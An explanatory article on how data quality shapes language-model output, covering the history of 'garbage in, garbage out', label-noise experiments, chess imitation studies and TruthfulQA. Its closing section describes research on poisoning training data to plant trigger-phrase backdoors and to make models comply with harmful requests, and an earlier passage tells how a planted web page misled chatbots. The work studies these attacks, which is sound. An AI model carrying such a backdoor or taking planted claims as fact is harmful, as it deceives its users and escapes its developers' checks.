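# Garbage in, garbage out: data quality in learned AI systems, and software that checks their output

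## What the principle says and what the proposed remedy is

"Garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) is a saying from the early years of computing. It means that a computer given faulty input will return faulty output, however well the computer works. People now apply it to artificial intelligence, especially to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text of very uneven quality. On this view, a chatbot's errors come from its training text, and the remedy is better text. A rival proposal is to leave the model unchanged and use a second program to catch mistakes in its output.

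### Where the saying comes from

The idea is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in nineteenth-century England, recalled that members of Parliament had twice asked him, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" He wrote that he could not imagine what "confusion of ideas" lay behind the question. He added a half-serious answer, which people quote less often, that his Analytical Engine could be built so that an operator could stop it, turn its wheels to wrong digits, and still get the next calculation right. He thought the feature useless because a sensible owner would keep the mechanism locked under glass.

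The earliest known printed use of the phrase is in a report on army mathematicians in *The Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, on 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* transcribes the report. William Mellin, a programmer in the Signal Corps, told the reporter, "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." He added that the machine could not correct them because it could not think for itself. For Mellin, the garbage was a sloppily written program, whereas later users of the phrase mostly mean bad data. The phrase was already connected with checking output, since the report introduces it while describing debugging, when programmers compared the results with the original requirements and decided whether to run the problem again.

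Nobody knows who coined the phrase. Books often credit George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use its 305 RAMAC computer, but the evidence is thin, as Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* recounts. In 2004 Fuechsel wrote in a blog comment that he had come up with the phrase while teaching in 1958 or 1959 and had believed ever since that he coined it, but he asked whether he really had. In August 2007 an anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia as fact, and another soon marked it as needing a citation. A book printed three years later made the same claim, and in 2011 Wikipedia's editors cited that book as the source. The order of events suggests that the book took the story from Wikipedia, but this is unproven. Mellin was using the phrase before Fuechsel's course began and did not claim to have invented it. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings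 in the Yale Book of Quotations*, gives a use from 1959 that names only "one consultant".

People also used the saying to assign blame. "The system is only as good as the men who operate it," Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward told the *Los Angeles Times* in July 1961, in a passage that Zimmer quoted in *GIGO (1961)* (2005). The historian James Sumner argues in *Garbage in, garbage out?* (2017) that the computer industry deliberately promoted the principle to present its machines as neutral tools that did precisely what their users told them. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that the saying also comforted people who feared for their jobs, because it made computers out to be dumb beasts in need of intelligent handlers. In a letter of December 1961, which Word Histories also reprints, W. E. Patton essentially proposed a checker. He complained that data-processing staff had coined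 "Gigo" to defend their position, when a proper system ought to include controls to secure the right result.

A second version of the saying, "Garbage in, gospel out", concerns the people who read the output. The National Library of Medicine quotes a 1969 US congressional report whose author wanted to rid laymen of the notion that this was what GIGO meant. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, includes the phrase in its entry *GIGO* as a sardonic comment on excessive trust in anything a computer has processed. Such trust is a separate problem from the error rate, because a wrong answer does more harm when it comes in a form people have learned to believe.

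### Why it was plainly true of fixed programs

For most of the history of computing, programs were lists of instructions that people wrote in advance. A payroll program, for example, might multiply hours worked by an hourly wage. If a clerk types 400 hours instead of the 40 on the timesheet, the program returns ten times the correct pay. The multiplication is correct, but the program can't recover the true figure because neither its rule nor its inputs contain it. The programmer could add a check that rejects any entry above 168, the number of hours in a week. This would catch 400, but not 48 typed for 40.

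The same thing happened with the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a central database that sent records on suspects to police across the United States. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Garbage In, Garbage Out* reported that FBI audits had found the database was sending out 12,000 false or inaccurate reports every day. State and local police had entered the errors, and the computer passed them on unchanged.

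### How a language model is made, and where bad input enters

A language model's developers write a learning procedure rather than rules for composing sentences. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model imitates a set of examples well. These examples are its *training data*.

The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, puts the number of such predictions in the billions or trillions and notes that most of the text comes from the internet. Companies often gather it by crawling the whole web and do not publish the result, as *When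 Words Change the Model* (2025) points out, so outsiders can seldom inspect the text. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or false. If a web page contains "the capital of Australia is Sydney", pretraining on it makes "Sydney" more probable after those words, just as pretraining on a correct page makes "Canberra" more probable.

The next stage is *post-training*, in which developers train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material: example answers to imitate, ratings from people who compare its replies, or rewards for solving problems whose answers are known. This turns a predictor of web text into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training accounts for a growing part of recent progress, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose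 AI.

Finally, someone uses the model and gives it a *prompt*, which is all the text it receives at that moment. The prompt contains the user's question and often instructions from the company that runs the service, attached documents, or web pages the service has just looked up. None of this changes the parameters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) therefore distinguishes what a model has stored in its parameters from what a product keeps in memory outside it, and recommends asking where a given product stores the information.

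Bad input can enter in three places. The training data may contain falsehoods. The feedback in post-training may be wrong, for instance when raters prefer a fluent mistake to a clumsy correct answer. And the prompt may include a false document, even if the model's training was sound. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, demonstrated this last problem with a false claim about himself. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that he spent about twenty minutes putting a page on his own website entitled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as talented at it. Google's "AI Overview", the summary at the top of its search results, could be manipulated in the same way, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Cleaning the training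 data would not have helped, since the chatbots found the page by searching the web.

### Three claims in one saying

People who apply the saying to language models tend to run together three claims of very different strength.

1. Output depends on input. Change the training data, the feedback or the prompt, and the answers change.
2. Output can be no better than input. If a fifth of the training examples are wrong, at least a fifth of the answers will be wrong.
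3. Good input guarantees good output. Remove the errors from the data and the model will stop making errors.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but it doesn't specify how much the output changes or in which direction. Reference works usually give the second claim as the principle's meaning. EBSCO's *Garbage in, garbage out (GIGO)* describes the output of an information system as "only as good as" its input. If *q*<sub>in</sub> is the share of the data that is correct and *q*<sub>out</sub> is the share of answers that are correct, the second claim is that *q*<sub>out</sub> ≤ *q*<sub>in</sub>, and the third is that if *q*<sub>in</sub> = 1, then *q*<sub>out</sub> = 1.

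The third claim reverses the saying and does not follow from it, but people easily make it. In a 2022 letter about schooling to a Texas newspaper, quoted by Word Histories, a great-grandmother set "good in/good out" beside "garbage in/garbage out" as though the two naturally went together. Mellin's 1957 remark already refutes the pairing, because a sloppy program gives a wrong answer even when its input figures are perfect.

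The second claim also doesn't hold for every fixed program. If a program reads ten thermometers in one room and three are broken, a reading taken at random is wrong three times in ten. But if the program reports the middle value, the temperature will still be about right, because the seven working thermometers agree and the middle value will be close to theirs. The payroll program had only one number for each fact, so it couldn't correct errors this way. A language model's training data repeats many facts thousands of times, so it is at least possible that the correct examples will outweigh the wrong ones.

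Each claim could be false while another is true, so each needs its own test. To test the first, a researcher trains the same model on two different sets of data and compares the answers. To test the second, the researcher scores both the data and the model against an answer key that is independent of the training data. To test the third, the researcher cleans the data as far as possible and counts the mistakes that remain. Whether a checker is still useful once the data are clean depends on the third claim, which there is good reason to doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists "Garbage in, Garbage out" as only one of several sources of error. Another is computational hardness. For example, no amount of accurate training text will enable a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message.

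### The proposed remedy

Richard Fulmer, a retired engineer and systems analyst, proposed one version of the remedy in a mid-2023 Econlib essay, when ChatGPT had become notorious for inventing court cases and quotations. He suggested that ChatGPT could vet what it takes in from the internet, and that independent programs, which he called front ends, could analyse its output. A user would type a question into the front end of his choice, which would pass it to ChatGPT and examine the reply. If the front end found a discrepancy, it could end the session or point out the problem to ChatGPT in the hope of getting a more reasonable answer. The user could read the whole exchange. Fulmer imagined rival companies selling such services, each with its own rules.

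The tests he proposed are of unequal worth. Some would work as he describes: if the only site reporting a celebrity's death is a sponsored page selling hair-growth products, the report is probably false, and a design for a perpetual motion machine contradicts the first law of thermodynamics. Others build in a contested opinion. He would have a front end doubt that corporate greed causes inflation, on the ground that some firm would always undercut the rest, and a program with that rule would flag answers for disagreeing with its author's economics. Rules are input too. Fulmer's own essay got a small demonstration of what outside checking can do when its first commenter observed that Proudhon wrote "Property is theft" and never "All property is theft", the wording Fulmer had taken apart as an example of a self-contradictory statement. (Fulmer replied that he had not cited Proudhon.)

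John Sowa, a computer scientist known for his work on representing knowledge in logical form, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of reasoning. In *ChatGPT is BS*, a message to an online forum, Sowa (2024) wrote that language models produce guesses whose truth is unknown. The technical word is *abductions*, hypotheses proposed because they would fit, and they need testing and deduction before anyone can trust them. A day later, Sowa (2024) explained that the models draw on more true information than a person could learn in a thousand years, mixed with a mass of false and irrelevant material. They have no method for telling which is which, and they keep no record of where an item came from, so they cannot weigh a source's reliability. In a further message, Sowa called the models a valuable addition to the AI toolkit but insisted that "somebody or something" must evaluate their output,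 which could be a person or one of the older logic-based programs that he thought far from obsolete. He had a stake in this, since he named his own company among those doing such work.

Sowa's claim that an unchecked answer is a hypothesis holds however good the models are, as long as they are sometimes wrong. He also made a bolder claim, that massive computation cannot make systems of this kind more intelligent, and recent evidence counts against it. According to Heise, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found large gains in mathematics and programming, alongside failures at tasks as simple as counting objects. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that hallucinations, the confident false statements that troubled Fulmer, have become less common. Sowa could fairly reply that he meant computation without methods of evaluation, and that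 post-training adds evaluation through ratings and rewards.

Fulmer wanted a second AI system and Sowa would accept any competent tester, so the remedy covers several quite different kinds of program. The *generator* is the model whose output needs checking, such as a chatbot that writes a recipe for twelve guests. A *checker* is any program that assesses the generator's output. A spelling checker run on the recipe is a simple example.

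A *critic* describes in words what is wrong with an output, as when a second chatbot reads a recipe and replies "step four uses butter, but the ingredients list has none." A *verifier* returns only a verdict or a score on whether the output is correct, as a sudoku app does when it marks a finished grid right or wrong. A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, such as a chatbot asked which of two recipes a beginner could follow more easily. The terms overlap. A judge told to answer only "correct" or "incorrect" is also acting as a verifier, and one that explains why it marked a recipe down is also a critic.

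## Random errors in training data, and how a model can be more accurate than its data

Experiments show that a model can be more accurate than its training labels when the mistakes in them are *random errors*, which favour no particular wrong answer. (A *label* is the answer attached to a training example, such as "7" for a picture of a seven.) For example, a model whose training labels are 81% wrong can get more than 19% of its answers right. This is possible because random errors are spread across the different wrong answers, while the correct labels for the same kind of example all agree, even if they are rare.

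### A vote among bad labels

Suppose 1,000 people label the same picture of a handwritten seven. One hundred of them look at the picture and answer correctly, and the other 900 pick one of the ten digits at random. About 90 of those 900 pick seven by luck, so about 190 people (19%) give the correct label, while about 90 people (9%) give each of the nine wrong labels.

Out of 1,000 labels, about 190 will be "7" and about 90 will be "3", with similar counts for the other wrong digits. The lead of "7" over "3" averages 100 and typically varies by about 16. The chance that any of the nine wrong digits appears as often as "7" is less than one in ten million. A program that reports the most common label will therefore almost certainly be right, although 81% of its input is wrong. The correct label only has to be more common than each wrong label, so it doesn't need a majority.

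More labels also make the correct digit more likely to win. With ten labels, "7" leads "3" by one on average, and some wrong digit will often tie or win. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so four times as many labels give four times the lead and only twice the variation.

A neural network, the kind of model behind both image classifiers and chatbots, usually trains on many different pictures of sevens rather than one picture with a thousand labels. Because the pictures resemble one another, an adjustment that helps with one tends to help with the rest, so the vote takes place across similar examples.

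### The limit for evenly spread errors

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved how much random label error a classifier can tolerate. Suppose there are *K* classes and each label is wrong with probability *e*, with the errors spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes. If *e* is less than (*K* − 1)/*K*, the error rate of a suitable classifier trained on these labels approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, as the number of examples grows without limit. For ten digits, the threshold is 90%, which is above the 81% in the hat example.

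The proof is short. For a given picture, let *p* be the probability that its true class is, say, "7", and let *s* be the probability that its label is "7". The label can be "7" because the true class is "7" and the label is correct, or because the true class is something else and the error happened to land on "7". Adding the two gives

*s* = (1 − *e*) *p* + (1 − *p*) *e*/(*K* − 1) = *e*/(*K* − 1) + [1 − *e* − *e*/(*K* − 1)] *p*.

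For the hat example, *s* = 0.09 + 0.10 *p*. The square bracket is positive exactly when *e* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, and *s* then increases with *p*, so the most common label is also the most probable true class. The classifier doesn't need the error rate as an input, because the errors don't change the ranking of the classes. When *e* equals (*K* − 1)/*K*, the bracket is zero, and all ten labels are equally common whatever the picture shows.

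The theorem assumes that the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes and that the error rate is the same for every picture. When Priebe and colleagues sent every error to the next digit up, so that a mislabelled 3 was always labelled 4, the limit fell from 90% to 50%, because above 50% the single wrong label is more common than the correct one. The theorem also assumes that the learner is *L*<sub>1</sub>-consistent, which means that with enough data its estimates of the label probabilities get arbitrarily close to the true ones, on average. Other researchers have proved this for some neural networks of particular sizes, trained in particular ways. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments, but their networks' accuracy still declined only slowly until the error rate neared the limit.

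The most demanding assumption is unlimited data. If the error rate in the example rises to 89%, just inside the limit, the correct label turns up 11% of the time and each wrong one 9.9%. Among 1,000 labels, the correct digit leads each wrong one by an average of only eleven. That is less than the typical random variation in the lead, so some wrong digit will often win. It would take more than 60,000 labels to make the correct digit as likely to win as it was at the original error rate. As the error rate approaches 90%, the number required grows without bound, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every error rate that the theorem allows. The lowest achievable error rate is also not always zero, since a badly smudged digit may be ambiguous to any reader.

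### What networks learned from mostly wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tested the idea in *Who Said What* (2017) using MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits. They changed some of the training labels to wrong digits at random. They did this once, before training, so that the network could not average out the errors by seeing the same picture with different labels. With correct labels, the network got 1.01% of the test pictures wrong. The error rate rose only to 2.29% when each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, and to 8.23% when the chance was 80%. With labels much worse than that, the error rate rose sharply.

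Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went further by keeping a set of correctly labelled examples and adding up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. With 100 added per correct example in the MNIST set of digits, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, and each wrong digit gets about ten. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, still recognised more than 90% of the test digits. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, recognised 40%. They also used two harder collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (a thousand).

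| Experiment | Correct labels in training | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, MNIST, half the labels wrong | 50% | 97.7% |
| Guan and colleagues, MNIST, four in five wrong | 20% | 91.8% |
| Rolnick and colleagues, MNIST, 100 random labels per clean one | 11% | over 90% |
| Rolnick and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 10 random labels per clean one | 18% | over 85% |
| Rolnick and colleagues, ImageNet, 5 random labels per clean one | 17% | over 70% |

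The ImageNet score is lenient because it counts an answer as correct if the true category is among the network's five best guesses. Even so, every row contradicts the claim that *q*<sub>out</sub> ≤ *q*<sub>in</sub>. The networks are small and old by present standards, but that is no reason to discount the result, because the larger networks in the study by Rolnick and colleagues tended to withstand the noise better.

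Bad labels still do harm. Rolnick and colleagues added random labels without removing any correct ones, and found that losing correct examples did more damage than gaining random ones. The network also needed more correct examples as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

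The square-root rule from the hat example predicts nearly this increase. If *r* is the number of random labels per clean one, the correct label's lead, as a share of all labels, is 1/(1 + *r*). To keep that lead equally large relative to the scatter, the total number of labels must grow as (1 + *r*)². Clean labels make up 1/(1 + *r*) of the total, so their number should grow in proportion to 1 + *r*. Going from ten to fifty random labels per clean one multiplies 1 + *r* by 4.6, and the measured requirement rose fivefold.

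The noisy examples reused the clean pictures, which might have made the task easier than it looked. Each picture appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, so the network could in principle have chosen the most frequent label for each picture separately. Rolnick and colleagues tested this with 2,500 clean labels, drawing the noisy examples either from the same pictures or from new ones. The results were essentially identical.

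They traced the cancelling to the way networks train. A network adjusts its parameters after each batch of examples, 128 at a time in most of these experiments, by averaging the changes that would reduce its error on each example. The changes for random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while the changes for correct labels add up. Bigger batches helped, as they should if this explanation is right. In a simulation of an infinitely large batch, extra noise made each adjustment smaller without changing its direction, and accuracy did not fall.

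Rolnick and colleagues also tested unevenly spread errors. With twenty random labels for each clean one, they gradually made one wrong digit more common until it was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two digits were nearly equally common. Choosing a wrong digit that networks easily confuse with the right one made little difference. Accuracy depended on the correct label keeping a small lead, and errors that remove this lead do not cancel out however much data there is.

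In the CIFAR-10 experiment, irrelevant extra pictures did less damage than relevant ones with the wrong labels. Pictures from a different collection, CIFAR-100, lowered accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. Pictures of pure static with random labels did no noticeable harm.

### Why plain imitation cannot beat the best expert

An image classifier outputs the label it rates highest, whereas a language model normally draws its next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. This makes a large difference when the data is noisy. A model that learned the hat example perfectly would give "7" a probability of 19% and every other digit 9%. It would be right if it output its top choice, but if it drew at random it would be wrong 81% of the time, the same error rate as its data.

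In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved this for any number of experts. Suppose that several chess players contribute equally to the training data and that a model learns to imitate the mixture perfectly. In any position, the model's probability for each move is then the average of the players' probabilities. The expected quality of its move is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time. This holds even with unlimited data and a model that can represent anything, but it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question.

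A model can get around the proof by choosing its answers differently. Programmers control the randomness of a model's choices with a number called the *temperature*. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the model in the hat example answers "7" 19% of the time. At 0.5 it answers "7" about 33% of the time, and at 0.1 about 99.5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest average probability across the experts, as if the experts had voted and the most popular answer had won. Zhang and colleagues showed that low-temperature sampling beats the best expert exactly when the most popular answer does.

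They tested the prediction on chess. Their data came from about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website, and they trained several models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time, without being given the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

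At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, although another passage of the paper puts the weaker of the two nearer 1450. They outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperature, as the proof requires. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

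Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by noting that a weak player may choose sensible moves for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. Different players blunder differently, so the vote removes many of the blunders and keeps the sensible moves. The measurements fit this explanation. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's chance of winning from a given position rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, so a few moments in the game accounted for much of the benefit.

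Diversity matters because a vote can remove only the mistakes on which the voters disagree. If every player chooses the same losing move, the vote selects it too. To measure diversity, Zhang and colleagues took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of the games and calculated how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The spread was greatest among players rated up to 1000 and smallest among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors.

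This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. They all had 50 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and played without seeing the board. A limit on what such a model can learn might also explain why the third did not pass 1500. Zhang and colleagues add that their result concerns the removal of errors, and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of any human expert. They also tested language tasks, and found that several models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. That supports low-temperature sampling, but does not show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text.

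### When each writer knows only a little

The chess proof assumes that all experts are equally likely to comment on everything. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, drops that assumption. The team kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the people, places and things in it with invented ones, so the model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs from their own partly mistaken versions of the facts, and the team trained a language model on those paragraphs.

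The effect in the hat example, which used pictures, also occurs with sentences. In one experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right, and the experts' errors were independent. A model trained on data from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top answer. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' own.

Real people often hold the same misconceptions, so in a second experiment each expert knew certain subjects and wrote mostly about those. Even when each expert had only 1% of the facts right, a model trained on text from enough experts came close to perfect accuracy. Here the model learns the correct answer because people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't, as lawyers comment on legal questions more than others do. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote outside their subjects.

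Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts known by different experts. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A model can therefore both average its sources and combine facts from them, though in this test it was much worse at combining.

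*Mixture of Masters* (2026) provides related evidence from chess. Researchers trained separate models on the games of individual grandmasters and added a component that combines them differently depending on the position. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the combination gained 15.0 points over the starting model on the paper's scoring scale, while the best single-grandmaster model gained 11.5. It also beat combinations of the same size whose parts had trained on randomly shuffled games, so the advantage came partly from keeping the players' styles separate. These comparisons between models do not show that any of them outplays a grandmaster.

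A record of who wrote what is useful if some sources are more reliable on some questions. Sowa complained that language models keep no such record. Guan and colleagues tested how much one helps, using photographs of the retina that doctors grade for signs of diabetic eye disease. Two doctors agreed on a grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph again later agreed with the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion made errors on 23.83% of the test images. When the researchers instead trained it to predict each doctor's grade separately, and then to learn how much weight to give each prediction, the error rate fell to 20.58%. The photographs and grades were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from information about individual doctors that averaging had removed.

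### What survives of the saying

A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* expresses the part of the saying that remains true. Let *T* be the truth about some question, *D* the data and *M* the model, and suppose that *M* depends on *T* only through *D*. Then

*I*(*T*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *D*),

where *I* is *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing narrows down another. Processing the data cannot add information about the truth that the data lacks. If all 1,000 people in the example had drawn their labels from the hat, no network of any size could have worked out the digit from their labels. The data must include everything the program receives. A program that looks up a fact or runs a test takes in new data, and the inequality then applies to the enlarged set.

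The inequality limits information rather than the share of correct answers, and many unreliable labels can together contain plenty of information. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes about 2.3 units of information, called *nats*. One label from the hat example carries about 0.037 nats, so certainty requires at least 63 such labels, and the example had 1,000. The model's error rate can be far lower than that of individual labels because the model draws on many labels for each answer.

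Guan and colleagues used the same measure to estimate how much noise reduces the value of labels. A label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.044 nats of information, compared with 2.3 for a clean label, so 60,000 noisy labels should be as useful as 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,150, clean ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results to training on the 60,000 noisy ones. The network still learned from the noisy labels, but the random errors had destroyed about 98% of their value.

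A dataset can be useful even when all its labels are wrong. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained a network on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, used it to relabel them, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these mistakes classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. This worked because the mistakes followed a pattern. A network that has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field as a frog, and a new network can still learn from that wrong label that frogs often appear against green backgrounds. The result is an exception to the rule that output can be no better than input, but it is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the information came originally from correct labels.

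The inequality also ignores how much computation is needed to get an answer from the information available. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and other board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. By the inequality's measure, AlphaZero added no information, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. But finding good moves from the rules alone takes an enormous amount of computation. Mathematicians likewise derive new theorems from axioms they already have.

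Finzi and colleagues propose *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when a program processes data it already has, which helps explain why training on computer-generated data can improve a model. They caution that the structure a model acquires is not guaranteed to be useful for a given task. Limited computing power might also prevent a model from learning something that its data fully determines. For example, a good pseudorandom number generator produces its whole output from a short secret key, but the output looks random to anyone who lacks the key and has only a realistic amount of time.

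## Systematic and planted errors, which more data does not cancel

Of the 1,000 people who labelled the handwritten seven, 81% were wrong, but the most common label was still right because the mistakes were spread over the other nine digits. Suppose instead that the seven has a very short top stroke and looks like a one. This time 250 people write "1", 190 write "7", and the other 560 labels are split evenly among the remaining eight digits. The share of correct labels is still 19%, but the most common label is "1", so a program that reports the most common label is wrong.

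This is a *systematic error*, a mistake that recurs in the same direction, and more labels only make the program more likely to repeat it. With ten labels, "7" outnumbers "1" by luck about 30% of the time. This falls to about 16% with 100 labels, about 0.2% with 1,000, and practically never happens with 10,000. Lowering the temperature, which helped the chess models, also makes this error worse. A language model that had learned these proportions exactly would answer "7" 19% of the time at temperature 1, but only about 6% at 0.1.

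Correcting 31 of the 1,000 labels from "1" to "7" would make the right answer the most common one, whereas adding a million labels from the same sort of people would not. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on any single question. Even if 95% of the labels in a collection of digits were correct, a network trained on it could still learn to misread every seven drawn in this style.

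### Popular mistakes in ordinary text

People copy mistakes from one another, so written text repeats many of the same errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested how readily language models repeat them. It used 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

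Lin and colleagues distinguished this from mistakes a model makes because it has not learned a task well. GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14812, when it is 152,643, and nothing in the training text makes that answer likely. The claim about arthritis, by contrast, is something people often write, so a model that imitated its training text perfectly would be likely to repeat it. They call such an answer an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that the training text makes likely. They predicted that larger models, which imitate text more closely, would make fewer mistakes like the multiplication error and produce more imitative falsehoods.

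The results fitted the prediction. The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. One model was 17% less truthful than another in its family that was about a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless reply about reflected light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The larger models did better on questions with the same phrasing but no misconception behind them, so the phrasing probably did not cause their false answers.

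There are reasons to give this trend somewhat less weight. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as a true answer, which favours models that give less informative replies, as the smaller ones did. They also removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, so more than half of the final set was chosen to be hard for that model, though other model families showed the same trend. They varied model size rather than how often each misconception appeared in the training text, so the experiment supports their explanation only indirectly.

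That number would not measure belief anyway. A model learns from how often people write something, and people mention the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck in novels, jokes and articles that debunk it. A popular mistake can therefore be more common in text than in what readers believe.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the wording of the options gave the answers away. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a replacement, on which the strongest model tested probably came close to human accuracy. Lin and colleagues had expected training with a goal other than imitation to improve truthfulness more than size alone would. Later chatbots were larger and had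 much more post-training, so their progress doesn't settle which mattered more, but it does show that a model need not keep repeating the misconceptions in its pretraining text.

### Planted documents

Common misconceptions build up without anyone intending to mislead a model, but someone can also plant material in training data on purpose, which is called *poisoning*. Rolnick and colleagues' work on random labels excludes this case by assuming that bad labels come from chance and not from an opponent, who has no reason to spread errors evenly.

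Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about twenty *tokens* (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

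They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase (here, writing gibberish). At every model size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers trained 72 models, repeating each set-up three times, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

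Extra clean text probably fails to dilute the planted documents because it doesn't contradict them. If the phrase appears only in the planted documents, they are the model's only evidence of what should follow it. The model can then learn the backdoor without getting worse at anything else, and ordinary tests that don't include the phrase will not reveal it.

For the same reason, the result doesn't imply that 250 pages could make a model get the capital of Australia wrong. Those pages would have to compete with all the ones that name Canberra. False pages are more likely to affect a model's answers on subjects that few people write about. Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs, for example, presumably had no other pages contradicting it.

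In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German. During fine-tuning (a short further round of training on a narrower set of examples), they made other models comply with harmful requests that those models would normally refuse. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied between set-ups.

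The experiments that trained models from scratch tested only gibberish output, which is easy to measure and does little harm. Anthropic notes that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with deliberate flaws. Anthropic adds in its summary that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into a company's training data, and that the effect would also have to survive post-training.

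### The same code with a different request

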